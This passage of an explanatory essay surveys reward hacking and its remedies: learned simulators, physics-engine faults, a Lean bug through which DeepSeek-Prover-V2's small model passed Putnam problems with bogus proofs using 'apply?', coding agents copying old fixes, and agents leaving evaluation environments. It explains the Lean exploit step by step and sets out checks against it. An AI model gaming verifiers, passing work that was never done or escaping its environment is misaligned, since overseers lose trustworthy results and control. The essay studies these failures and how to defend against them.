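In the top row, where the temperature is 0.1, the monsters never fire whatever the player does. *World Models* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, explains that the network gets stuck predicting that nothing happens. Any controller gets a nearly perfect score there without exploiting anything, so it learns nothing. Too much randomness also hurts performance, as the fall from 1,092 to 753 in the real game shows. The researchers had to find a suitable temperature by trial and error.

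A different reward probably would not have helped. Surviving as long as possible is the right goal in Doom, and the same reward produced good players once the environment was better. The designers could have rewarded each dodged fireball, but the same network would have determined when a fireball appeared and whether it missed. In the other games, the labels were true, though the agent reached them in unwanted ways. Here, "still alive" was true in the learned environment but would have been false after the same moves in Doom.

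The problem has persisted as learned simulators have improved. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examines neural simulators of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The rebuilt simulators predicted held-out recordings accurately. Policies trained in them fell in at most 0.2% of 512 simulated episodes, but they fell in all 80 test episodes outside the learned simulators.

The audit traces this to the training data: 10,000 recorded moments of walking without a single fall. The part of the simulator that should recognise a fall therefore had no examples to learn from. Even when given the true history of a robot that would fall within 0.2 seconds, it predicted the fall in at most 12% of cases. The failed policies' states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as those of a policy trained by the simulator's original developers.

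A reward machine that provably never rewards a fallen robot would not have helped, because its label for "has fallen" would have come from the same simulator. Accuracy on recordings did not reveal the problem either, because a reinforcement learning agent reaches states outside the recordings.

### Contact physics in robot simulators

Most robot simulators still use physics that people wrote by hand, and contact is the difficult part. The engine moves objects forward in small time steps, so two solid objects can end up overlapping, and the engine then has to push them apart. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning can favour policies that exploit such overlaps, sudden false impulses, or contacts that stick when they should slide. The faults an agent can find depend on settings such as the length of the time step and the shapes used to detect collisions.

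*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent investigation of such faults. It shows in detail how a physics fault can change whether a policy gets credit for success. In one episode, a robot put a can into a basket and let go. In a single 4-millisecond step, the can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although the robot wasn't touching it. The can flew out of the basket, and the benchmark recorded a failure. The paper studied finished policies rather than ones in training, so its results don't show an agent learning to exploit a fault.

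The cause was a size limit in PhysX, the physics engine, which ignores triangles below that limit when it calculates distances. Small pieces of the basket's thin wall fell below it, so the engine calculated that the can was about 2 centimetres inside the wall when the two were not touching, and removed the false overlap with one violent push. Zhou and colleagues lowered the limit from 2⁻²³ to 2⁻⁴⁶, the value in a later version of the engine, and kept the rule for success the same. On five tasks with containers, the false pushes disappeared and one policy succeeded in 98 of 100 episodes instead of 89. Its results on 39 other tasks hardly changed.

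The fault sometimes helped the robot. Nineteen of this policy's successes on the five tasks contained a false push, and in some the can may have flown up and landed back in the basket. When the researchers replayed the same actions with the push slowed down, 10 of the 19 became failures. An agent in training would have received the full reward for those ten. On another benchmark, the audit found objects that stuck to a gripper after it opened. An agent might learn to use this to carry things it cannot grasp.

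A more obvious repair, limiting how fast the engine may push objects apart, kept the can from flying away. But when Zhou and colleagues left the limit on for whole episodes, success on a similar task, placing an object in a basket, dropped from 90% to 50%. The limit evidently interfered with contacts that the robot needed.

Dharna and colleagues' collection includes an agent that learned an unexpected movement in a physics engine. In a standard test, a simulated humanoid has to walk forwards as fast as it can, and the episode normally ends if its torso drops below a certain height. Batra and colleagues removed this rule to see what other ways of walking their algorithm would find. They were looking for gaits that covered every possible share of time each foot could spend on the ground, and they assumed that zero for both feet was impossible. The humanoid fell over at once and learned to push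 itself along on its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air, with its feet hardly ever touching the ground.

This resembles the simulated body that slid along instead of walking, and a simple reward could have prevented it. A reward machine that reads a label for "torso too low" can move to a terminal state and give no further reward, which affects the agent's total reward in the same way as the rule that Batra and colleagues removed.

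### Faulty objectives and faulty environments

Dharna and colleagues classify the StarCraft shields and the CoastRunners lagoon as flawed rewards, and the surfing, the StarCraft handover and the vanishing fireballs as environmental weaknesses. They accept that the boundary is fuzzy. They write that the handover would have counted as a flawed reward if the StarCraft team had repaired it with a penalty. They say the same label could easily have applied to the hiders who ran away forever, because that repair changed both the playing area and the reward.

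This makes the grouping depend on how developers repair a bug. Two laboratories could find the same bug, repair it differently, and file it under different headings. The flawed-reward group has the same problem. One agent in that group was supposed to explore the world of a Pokémon game and earned points whenever the screen looked unfamiliar. It stayed in its first town, where moving water and flowers kept producing slightly new pictures. Its developer changed the reward by raising the threshold for novelty, but the original reward might have worked if the flowers had been still.

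Comparing label traces is a better test of whether a restricted reward is enough, because it gives an answer before anyone has chosen a fix. With the labels the designers had, box surfing and the StarCraft handover can produce the same traces as intended play. In Q*bert, a label for completed levels is enough to distinguish the blinking platforms glitch from intended play. The answer always depends on which labels are available, and designers can add more.

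Designers could in principle extend the reward until it reads the entire state of the simulator. For almost any glitch that leaves a trace in the state, they could then write a reward that penalises it. But to recognise impossible movements that nobody has seen before, the labelling function would need its own model of how objects should move, which would make it a second physics engine that checks the first. The reward machine would still be small and easy to analyse, but most of the difficulty would have moved into the labelling function, which the analysis does not cover.

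Zhou and colleagues' audit gives some idea of how well a modest version of this works. Their program flags an object that suddenly speeds up at a contact when neither gravity nor the robot can explain the speed. Designers could use the flag as a label and withhold the reward from any episode that raises it. On the task with the can and the basket, human raters agreed with 37 of the 40 flags they reviewed. On two other benchmarks, with the same thresholds, only 26% and 30% of the reviewed flags were real faults. Using the label on those benchmarks would have withheld the reward from far more sound episodes than faulty ones.

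## Exploits in proof checkers and coding workspaces

Zhou and colleagues' program for spotting impossible movements was often wrong because nobody has an exact test for them, but mathematical proofs can be checked exactly. In the programming language Lean, people can write a theorem and its proof so precisely that a computer can check every step, and several laboratories use it to train language models. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, trained models with a reward of 1 for each proof that Lean verified and 0 for any other. They also gave an extra reward early in training for following a planned outline. Without that extra reward, a reward machine for this task would need only one label, "accepted". One of the models still scored points with proofs that Lean's checker had never checked.

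### The kernel and the programs around it

Lean checks proofs with its kernel, a fairly small program that compares each step of a finished proof with fixed logical rules. People and models almost always write tactics, which are commands that tell Lean how to build a proof in the form the kernel reads. The tactic `linarith`, for example, looks for a proof of a linear inequality. Lean's front end runs the tactics, passes the result to the kernel and prints any errors or warnings. To train or test a model, a laboratory adds a server that sends proofs to the front end and reads the returned messages.

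*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes the kernel as a trust boundary. When the kernel accepts a proof, that establishes one particular formal statement. It doesn't guarantee that the statement means what its author intended or that the server reported the result correctly.

The programs around the kernel are unrestricted, and users can even change Lean's syntax. Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers, pointed out that anyone could redefine the word `theorem` so that it does nothing. Lean would then accept a file that appears to prove a false statement, even if the kernel were working correctly, because the kernel would have nothing to check.

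### How `apply?` hid a missing proof

When someone is stuck on a proof, the `apply?` tactic searches Lean's library for results that might help with the current goal and prints suggestions. If none of them finishes the goal, `apply?` fills the gap with a placeholder called `sorry` so that the person can continue with the rest of the proof. Since `sorry` can stand in for any proof, even of 1 = 0, Lean normally prints a warning that the theorem uses it. A server that checks for this warning will reject the proof.

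In version 4.9.0, the version that Ren and colleagues used, the warning could disappear. Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, a thread on the Lean community's forum, worked out how:

1. `apply?` inserted a special kind of placeholder, which is meant for places where Lean has already reported an error. Lean hides later error messages that contain such a placeholder. But `apply?` had not reported an error.
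2. Another line of the proof left a detail about types undecided. Lean raised an error about this, but the message contained the placeholder, so Lean hid it.
3. The hidden error still stopped Lean from processing the theorem any further. Lean never reached the step that adds the theorem to its record of proved results, which is also when the kernel checks the proof and Lean prints the warning about `sorry`.

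The front end therefore printed no errors or warnings, although the theorem wasn't in Lean's record. Morrison called this a bad fault in the user interface but not in Lean's logic, because nobody could use the missing theorem to prove anything else. A mathematician would notice the problem when trying to use the theorem later, but in a benchmark no later proof depends on it.

A change in version 4.13.0 that looked unrelated removed this form of the fault. Zhu then found a variant that still worked in the newest version, and the developers fixed it in version 4.20.0.

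The label "accepted" was unsound, in the sense used for the key-and-exit grid. The server set it to true when it detected no errors, which is weaker evidence than a kernel-checked proof.

### DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and the Putnam problems

Ren and colleagues trained two models, one with 671 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. Each could either write out its reasoning before a proof or give the proof directly. One test was PutnamBench, a set of 658 formal problems from a difficult mathematics competition for American and Canadian undergraduates. The larger model solved 49 of them when it wrote out its reasoning and had 1,024 attempts at each problem.

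In the early version of the paper, the small model, giving proofs directly, unexpectedly solved 13 problems that the large one had not. This raised the combined total to 62. Under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", Ren and colleagues noted that the small model often used two library items about cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets. They suggested that this technique helped with problems involving counting finite sets.

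The small model did much worse on PutnamBench when it wrote out its reasoning, though it did better on the other four benchmarks, which in hindsight was a warning sign. The table gives the model's results with the largest number of attempts reported for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Proof given directly | Reasoning written first |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F (test half) | 75.0% | 82.0% |
| ProofNet (test half) | 24.7% | 29.6% |
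| ProverBench | 49.5% | 51.7% |
| CombiBench | 8 problems | 10 problems |
| PutnamBench | 23 problems | 11 problems |

Readers found the problem within a day. On 1 May 2025, Wang Jingting wrote in the forum thread *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, which Jiang (2025) started, that both of the small model's example proofs in the paper's appendix used `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing of substance. Other contributors ran the proofs and also found ordinary mistakes. One proof contained an invalid chain of equations, and in the other, a step before `apply?` failed.

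Using cardinal numbers in a proof can leave a detail about types undecided, which is the second condition for the fault. The paper had given a different reason for why they mattered. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, counted at least three bad proofs, two of them the small model's Putnam solutions and the third a solution to a problem in miniF2F, a collection of school-level competition problems. *LeanTree* (2025) identifies the same two Putnam solutions as incorrect. It suggests that the small model may have beaten the large one on such problems because only the small one had learned to exploit `apply?`.

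It is unclear how many of the 13 extra solutions were bad. According to posts in Jiang's thread from August 2025, a revised version of the paper acknowledged that the small model had used the fault to pass several PutnamBench problems. The revision also said that the large model's outputs did not show this behaviour.

The main result changed little. George Tsoukalas, who runs the PutnamBench leaderboard, ran all 49 of the large model's proofs through a stricter checker, and they all passed. He also compared the formal statements with the original problems and found that two were faulty in ways that made them much easier. After the correction, the model's score was 47.

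It is less certain which model wrote the bad miniF2F proof. In the revised paper's table of problems solved by the large model, the count for that group of problems fell from 18 to 17. One contributor to Jiang's thread took this as evidence that the large model wrote the proof. But according to the table's caption in the early version, these results were collected throughout training, when a 7-billion-parameter model did much of the proof search, so either model could have written it.

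The models had many chances to discover the fault. In each round of reinforcement learning, Ren and colleagues generated 32 proofs for each of 256 problems, or 8,192 proofs in total. Zhu remarked in Jiang's thread that a model only has to write `apply?` once to discover that it works. Rute wondered why, then, the model had not used it on everything. Part of the reason is that in version 4.9.0, a short proof of a false statement by `apply?` alone still produced the warning, so a model received no reward unless the proof also left a detail about types undecided. The small model habitually combined the two, which is circumstantial evidence that training had reinforced the combination.

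### An audit of every accepted proof

Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, checked systematically for bad proofs, though their main aim was to compare two ways of using a trained prover. Both methods had the same number of complete attempts per problem. In plain sampling, the prover repeatedly writes complete proofs. In their tree search, the same prover also proposes and scores intermediate steps, and the program spends more attempts on steps that have scored well or led to accepted proofs.

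Vamshi and Yang used Lean to list the axioms behind every accepted proof from three provers on four benchmarks. Lean treats `sorry` as an axiom, so it appears in the list even if the proof never contains the word. They removed any proof that depended on it. If such a proof also contained the suspicious pattern with `apply?`, they deleted the pattern and confirmed that Lean no longer accepted the rest.

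All of the bad proofs came from the small DeepSeek model on PutnamBench:

| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems solved before the audit | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Plain sampling | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

Tree search produced more than twice as many bad proofs as plain sampling. Vamshi and Yang don't attribute the counts to the search, though they allow that it could increase the number of bad proofs from a model that already tends to cheat. Their caution seems right, because with 128 attempts the audit removed 44% of the solutions from plain sampling and 43% of those from tree search. The search therefore seems to have found more good proofs as well as more bad ones. With 32 attempts the shares were 31% and 41%, but these come from a single run and small counts.

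The bad proofs would still have distorted the comparison. Before the audit, tree search with 128 attempts appeared to solve 26 more problems than plain sampling, but the real difference was 15.

A model seems to need some knowledge of a subject to use the exploit in it. On a physics benchmark of 200 problems, the small DeepSeek model produced the suspicious pattern for only one problem, and Lean rejected all of those attempts. Vamshi and Yang suggest that the model did not know enough formal physics to write the surrounding code.

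The audit used Lean 4.15.0, although the original form of the fault had disappeared in 4.13.0. When Morrison tested a small example in 4.15.0, Lean recorded the theorem and printed the usual warning about `sorry`. Vamshi and Yang confirmed that the pattern still produced theorems that depended on `sorry` in their version, so the kernel had at least received something to check. It isn't clear why the server's scan for `sorry` missed these theorems, but upgrading Lean was evidently not enough to protect this evaluation.

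### Stricter checks

Rute listed four checks that the DeepSeek team could have run against the original fault. As far as he could tell, they had relied only on a tool that sends text to Lean and returns its messages.

| Check | What it does | Would it have caught the bad proofs? |
|---|---|---|
| Building the files | Looks for errors | No |
| lean4checker | Runs the kernel again on every recorded theorem | No |
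| Axiom check | Lists the axioms behind a named theorem | Yes |
| Autograder | Compares a submission with a reference file | Yes |

Rute describes lean4checker as the gold standard in general, but it would have found nothing wrong here because the bad theorem was not in the record. The other two checks succeed because they look for a particular theorem by name. With the axiom check, Lean would have reported that the theorem did not exist, not that it depended on `sorry`. Rob Lewis had written the autograder to mark students' homework. When he and Morrison tried it on a small example of the fault, it reported that the theorem was missing from the submission.

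Axiom checks can also be faulty. While investigating `apply?`, contributors to Jiang's thread found that a test release of version 4.19.0 could report that a theorem depended on no axioms when its whole proof was `sorry`. Version 4.18.0 gave the correct result for the same file. A laboratory that upgraded to avoid the `apply?` fault and relied only on the axiom check would have been exposed to this one.

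An axiom check normally allows only Lean's three standard axioms, so it also guards against the cruder trick of declaring the desired theorem as an axiom and then citing it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that evaluations forbid new axioms in problem files and in anything those files import.

Another remedy is to ban certain tactics. *LeanTree* bans `apply?` unless the user asks for it. This may reject a few valid proofs, since `apply?` sometimes finds a result that finishes the goal. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also want evaluations to ban or tightly restrict `native_decide`, which proves a statement by compiling a calculation and running it. Such a proof relies on Lean's whole compiler being correct, and compiler bugs have led to proofs of false statements.

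The Lean community has since released an independent checker called comparator, which accepts only a conservative set of axioms and excludes `native_decide`. Ammanamanchi and colleagues welcome it but warn that it does not solve every problem. Their example is the `apply?` fault, which lay below the level of tactics. They recommend using comparator alongside patched versions of Lean and axiom checks. They also want the training reward to include the strictest available checks because, in their view, "RL-trained provers will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". The auditing tool *ProofGate* combines an axiom check and a list of banned tactics with two tests of the problem statement. One looks for counterexamples, and the other scores how well the formal statement matches the original problem.

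Strict checking takes more computing time, which matters when each round of a training run produces thousands of proofs. A contributor to Rute's thread argued that laboratories should accept the extra computing time, because discovering a fault after training wastes much more. The contributor also warned that an axiom check would have caught this exploit but might not catch the next one.

In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). Anthropic had recently announced a complete formal proof of the theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. Trail of Bits had found a bug in Lean that made a very short bogus proof appear to be checked. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and the developers fixed it in the first test release of 4.34.0.

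These remedies all keep the rule of 1 point for an accepted proof, but most make acceptance depend more directly on the kernel and less on the programs around it. This resembles Sassaman and colleagues' advice to keep code that handles untrusted input simple. Proof checking suits that advice unusually well because the simple program, the kernel, already exists. The hide-and-seek researchers had no comparable program to decide whether a seeker had reached the fort properly.

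### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Even a perfect checker would not catch the second fault that Tsoukalas found. The two Putnam statements he corrected had valid proofs but did not express the original problems. This resembles the mistake of rewarding a chess program for captures, and the remedy is to correct the statement.

Lean's conventions make such mistakes easy. Every arithmetic operation has to return something, so 2 divided by 0 is 0, and with natural numbers 2 − 3 is also 0. A translator who forgets this can change a problem without noticing. Translators also leave out necessary conditions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a linear algebra exercise that omitted the condition that a space be finite-dimensional.

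Contradictory assumptions are especially easy to exploit, because any conclusion follows from them. One CombiBench problem was supposed to require that a number be the smallest with a certain property, but the formal version of that requirement could never be satisfied. A model could prove the theorem by deriving the contradiction, without doing the combinatorics, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof. According to posts in Jiang's thread, the revised DeepSeek paper includes an example of its model exploiting inconsistent assumptions in a CombiBench problem.

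Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs to look for such defects in 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. The programs raised 4,833 findings. Most were warnings about possible problems, such as a division without a guard against zero. Of the findings, 398 had a machine-checked demonstration of the defect, such as a counterexample or a contradiction in the assumptions. Several of the benchmark versions are copies of one another, so the counts include duplicates.

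No program can find every defect of this kind. Lean can express the statement that a given program never halts, so an algorithm that recognised every false statement would solve the halting problem. Defective statements can also lower a model's score, because a false statement has no proof if its assumptions are consistent.

### Answers left in coding workspaces

Coding workspaces have no equivalent of the kernel. In a typical task, a model receives a code repository with a bug and earns 1 point if a set of tests passes after its changes. Developers reported in November 2026 that models in one training run had recovered finished fixes from version history and from files left over from earlier builds.

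The label "all tests pass" was true in these cases, and the recovered code may have been exactly what a programmer would want. But the developers wanted the model to learn to repair software, and copying a repair teaches it little. If the reward depends only on test results, copying a repair can score as high as writing one, because the final code can be identical. The developers could add a label for looking at old versions, but programmers have good reasons to do that, and the label would not cover answers found anywhere else. Removing the answers from the workspace is simpler and requires no change to the reward.

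Hardening means changing an environment in this way, so that an exploit no longer works but the reward stays the same. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measures its effect directly. Across 13 models, the share of episodes with an exploit ranged from 0% to 13.9%. Exploits were more common on more difficult variants of the tasks, as one would expect if models take shortcuts when honest work is less likely to succeed. Hardening reduced the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7% in relative terms, without reducing success on the tasks. These figures imply a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%.

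That is a large improvement for a change that doesn't alter the reward. The remaining 0.8% could still matter in training. If the same rate held in a run with 8,192 attempts per round, as in DeepSeek's, about 65 attempts in each round would contain an exploit. The 0.8% also excludes any exploits that nobody knew how to detect.

A workspace with a network connection is harder to secure, because its environment includes other people's computers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August 2026, covers OpenAI agents that had left the environment in which OpenAI was evaluating them. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*.

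## Guarantees about the physical world

Hardening works only if somebody can edit the environment. Developers can delete old fixes from a code repository or add a missing test for zero to a grid, but nobody can change the physics that a warehouse robot acts in or list everything that physics allows. An experiment with electronic circuits shows how easily a designer can overlook something important.

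### The evolved radio

An oscillator is a circuit that produces a steadily repeating signal. It normally gets its timing from a capacitor, which stores charge and releases it through a resistor. Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe Layzell's attempt to produce one without capacitors that would run at 25 kHz, or 25,000 cycles per second. A computer connected ten transistors through a board of electronic switches, and a genetic algorithm kept and recombined the arrangements that scored best. The computer tested every arrangement on the real board and scored it as

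a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|).

Here a is the strength of the output signal and f is its frequency, both averaged over 20 samples taken 100 microseconds apart. f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of the 20 frequencies, and k is a constant. A circuit scored well if its output was strong, close to 25 kHz, and steady for the 2 milliseconds of sampling. Layzell rewarded strength even when the output was only noise, because transistors connected at random almost never oscillate and the search needed something to improve at first.

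Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored highly but did not oscillate stably. They used the circuit board's metal tracks as an aerial and amplified radio signals from nearby computers. These signals were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score.

A careful reader of the formula might have noticed that it rewards noise and that the sampling window is short. The reader could not have discovered the radio signals this way, because f is the frequency at the output, regardless of the signal's source. The experimenters knew that a circuit could pick up the hum of Britain's 50 Hz mains supply, so they made the score ignore frequency at 60 Hz or below to avoid giving credit for it.

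A longer sampling window might have exposed the radios, whose frequency the experimenters saw fluctuate on an oscilloscope, but it would not have exposed some of the other circuits. A few genuine oscillators worked until somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope as a path to ground and stopped working without it.

Bird and Layzell were pleased with the radio, since they wanted to know how new senses evolve. They argue that a simulation could hardly have produced it, because a programmer has to decide in advance which outside influences can affect the circuit. A simulated laboratory without radio waves would have been easier to check but inaccurate. When they simulated the successful oscillators, with all the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuit, the simulated circuits did not oscillate. A proof based on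 that simulation could have concluded that a circuit never oscillates when the real one did.

### Models that allow too much

Formal verification, which proves properties of systems mathematically, usually avoids such mistakes by making the environment model too broad rather than too narrow. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes the standard setup. A verifier checks whether a model of the system satisfies a given property in a model of its environment, and normally gives a counterexample if it does not. The environment model is typically an over-approximation, meaning that it may include behaviours that the real environment cannot produce. If the model includes everything that can really happen, and every behaviour in it satisfies the property, then the property holds in reality too.

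Suppose a driverless car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and has to stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle. It takes at most half a second to react, so it covers at most 10 metres before braking. It then decelerates at μg, where g is 9.8 metres per second squared and μ is the coefficient of friction between tyres and road. At speed v, the braking distance is v²/(2μg). The engineers don't know μ, but they are confident that it is always between 0.4 and 0.8.

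| Friction μ | Braking distance | Total stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25.5 m | 35.5 m |
| 0.6 | 34.0 m | 44.0 m |
| 0.4 | 51.0 m | 61.0 m |
| 0.1 (outside the range) | 204.1 m | 214.1 m |

The car will stop in time if it starts to react when it is still 62 metres away. The proof uses only the lowest friction coefficient in the range, 0.4. Deceleration during braking is always at least 0.4 × 9.8 = 3.92 metres per second squared, so the braking distance is at most 400/7.84, or about 51 metres. The proof therefore holds even if friction jumps between 0.4 and 0.8 a thousand times a second, which the model allows although it doesn't happen on real roads.

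The guarantee is sound but cautious. On a dry road with friction of 0.8, the car leaves 26 metres more than it needs to stop. The guarantee also holds only if the friction is within the assumed range. On ice with friction of 0.1, a car that began to react 62 metres from the obstacle would hit it at about 62 km/h.

This kind of proof largely avoids undecidability. Idealised physical systems can be Turing-complete, and the exact motion of rubber on asphalt may be too hard to predict, but the engineers need only a bound on it. The same method could extend a check on a reward machine. If a finite model allows every label trace that the real robot can produce, searching the model and the machine together can prove that the robot never earns a reward without satisfying some property. Unlike the table for the key-and-exit machine, such a proof could use facts about the world, such as how far the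 robot can move in one step.

### When nobody knows what to model

Seshia and colleagues list environment modelling as the first of five main challenges for verified AI. For a device driver, the boundary between the system and its environment is clear, and an over-approximation of the environment usually works. For a driverless car in rush-hour traffic, they write, it may be impossible to define all the variables that matter, let alone every way they can change.

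The evolved radio illustrates the problem. If Layzell's team had used a model that allowed any voltage on any track of the circuit board, a verifier could have found a counterexample in which a circuit scored well by amplifying an outside signal. Nobody would have needed to know where the signal came from. But someone would first have had to model the tracks as possible inputs, though an engineer would regard them as wiring.

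Allowing almost anything in the environment model may guard against unknown influences, but it makes the verifier report too many failures that would never happen. Seshia and colleagues warn that these reports can make verification useless in practice. If the traffic model lets a pedestrian appear at any point on the road at any moment, every moving car fails the check. Similarly, including ice in the range of friction would require the car in the example to leave a gap of 215 metres, which is unrealistic in a city.

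They propose looking for assumptions that are sufficient for the proof and that the system can monitor while it runs. The braking proof assumes friction of at least 0.4, so the car should keep checking that this is true and slow down if it isn't. The monitor has to detect a failed assumption early enough for the car to respond, but a car may discover ice only when its wheels start to slip, by which time 62 metres is already too short.

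Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, asks how we can trust the description of the environment, since a proof assumes that it is correct. Wing suggests checking it by other means, such as statistical tests, or starting with a description small enough for people to inspect and refining it as verification exposes errors. Both suggestions are sensible, but neither is a proof, so the guarantee rests partly on ordinary evidence.

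### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose 17 authors include Seshia and Wing, proposes applying this method to very capable AI systems. It describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, according to the world model, the AI satisfies the specification or has at most a certain probability of violating it. The AI can remain a black box if the verifier can check its outputs.

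The safety specification plays a similar role to a restricted reward, and Dalrymple and colleagues count reward functions with an upper limit as a special case of such a specification. They want a limit so that an AI can satisfy the specification completely and then has no reason to keep optimizing. The key-and-exit machine has such a limit because it never gives more than 1 point.

They rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Level 0 has no model, only assumptions implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a learned black-box simulator, like the one in which a Doom-playing agent learned to extinguish fireballs. Higher levels use models people can test or fully audit, and at level 4 a proof connects the model to the laws of physics. Level 5 again has no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. The table for the key-and-exit machine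 comes close to level 5, but only for labels.

The proposal also protects against errors in the model. A monitor compares what happens with what the model predicts, and if the two diverge, a simpler backup system takes over. The backup is needed because switching off the AI isn't always safe, for example when it is driving a car on a motorway.

Ammann, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, describes a version of this arrangement in which the verifier only has to prove that the backup could still take over safely a couple of steps ahead, not that the main controller is safe in the long run. Suppose the car in the braking example cannot exceed 20 metres per second and chooses an action ten times a second, so it covers at most 2 metres per step. As long as the obstacle is at least 66 metres away, the main controller can do anything for two more steps and still leave the 62 metres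 that the backup needs to stop. The check doesn't involve the main controller's neural network, but it does rely on an accurate measurement of the distance, so the problem of unsound labels remains.

### Objections and replies

Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They proved that certain bugs could not make the software fail, but they proved nothing about the parachute, the weather or a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk. Driverless cars do not come with a proof that they won't crash, despite millions of dollars of investment.

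Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is enough to prove that something with a higher melting point won't melt. The braking example works in the same way. So the objection doesn't rule out useful guarantees about physical systems, but somebody has to justify the 50-degree bound with evidence from outside the proof. This can be hard, as one of Ammann's own examples shows. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but nobody had proved a limit on the simulation's error.

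Critics also doubt that anyone can model the world well enough for the most dangerous uses of AI. Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection, and one of their three answers is that a proof can account for the model's uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, this is about 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The bound ε must also hold for whatever the agent chooses to do. An error rate measured during ordinary driving may be far too low for a policy that training has pushed towards situations where the model is wrong.

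Another answer is that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can make complicated plans that work reliably, and then the world must be predictable enough to model. This is less convincing because, as with exploits in games, an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a verifier has to bound the results of every plan the AI might propose. The remaining answer is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't show that a strong guarantee will follow.

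The sharpest disagreement is about biology. One of the paper's examples is an AI that checks whether a DNA sequence could be used to harm people before a machine synthesises it. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, said that proving sequences safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson points out that in 2022 researchers could simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A commenter on the same post called this unfair because the paper also proposes a much narrower goal, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The paper does contain both proposals, and the critics are right about the broad one. The narrow one is more plausible because the machine could compare each sequence with a fixed list, which requires no model of the human body, though it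 would not stop dangerous sequences missing from the list.

They also disagree about how strong the promise is. Dickson reads the proposal as aiming for a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñé replies that it aims for a quantified bound on the risk, which need not be zero. Martinez Suñé's is a fair reading of the 2024 paper, but some supporters go further. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark wants harm to be impossible according to the laws of physics, which would require a world model with no errors.

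Hatfield-Dodds, who had turned down an offer to co-author the paper, was not persuaded by Ammann's reply. In a comment below it, Hatfield-Dodds called the agenda "vaporware", in effect demanding a working demonstration, and added that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The point about monitoring is too strong, because the guarantee is conditional on the model and the monitor checks that condition, much as Seshia and colleagues had recommended in 2017.

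### The turn towards software

The largest attempt at one was Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that Dalrymple directed. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme originally aimed to show that the most advanced AI could deliver economic value in business- and safety-critical domains. ARIA planned to give a non-profit £18 million to develop the machine learning for this, and funded a first phase in which teams prepared full proposals. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists that part of the programme as cancelled.

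In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that general-purpose AI models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon have many of the required abilities anyway. The programme moved its effort to the mathematical tools for writing models and specifications, and ARIA expected the first applications to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. In April 2026, ARIA (2026) announced that Ammann had taken over from Dalrymple and that the programme was turning towards formal methods for cybersecurity.

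ARIA said the reason for the cancellation was that AI was progressing faster than expected, so the cancellation is not evidence that the method fails. But the environment in the new applications is mostly other software or a digital chip, for which an exact model often already exists, so these applications won't settle the argument about DNA or traffic.

Other researchers have moved in the same direction. A newsletter formerly called *Progress in GSAI* became *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025), partly because its author found the old framing too much like science fiction. It reported a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, for which language models had to write programs and prove them correct. They succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in a version of Rust and 27% in Lean. On a related task in Dafny, the success rate had risen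 from 68% to 96% in a year. Models have improved a great deal since, so these figures are probably higher now. The Guaranteed Safe AI seminar in March 2026 was again about benchmarks for proofs about software (Lummis, 2026, *GSAI Seminar March 2026*).

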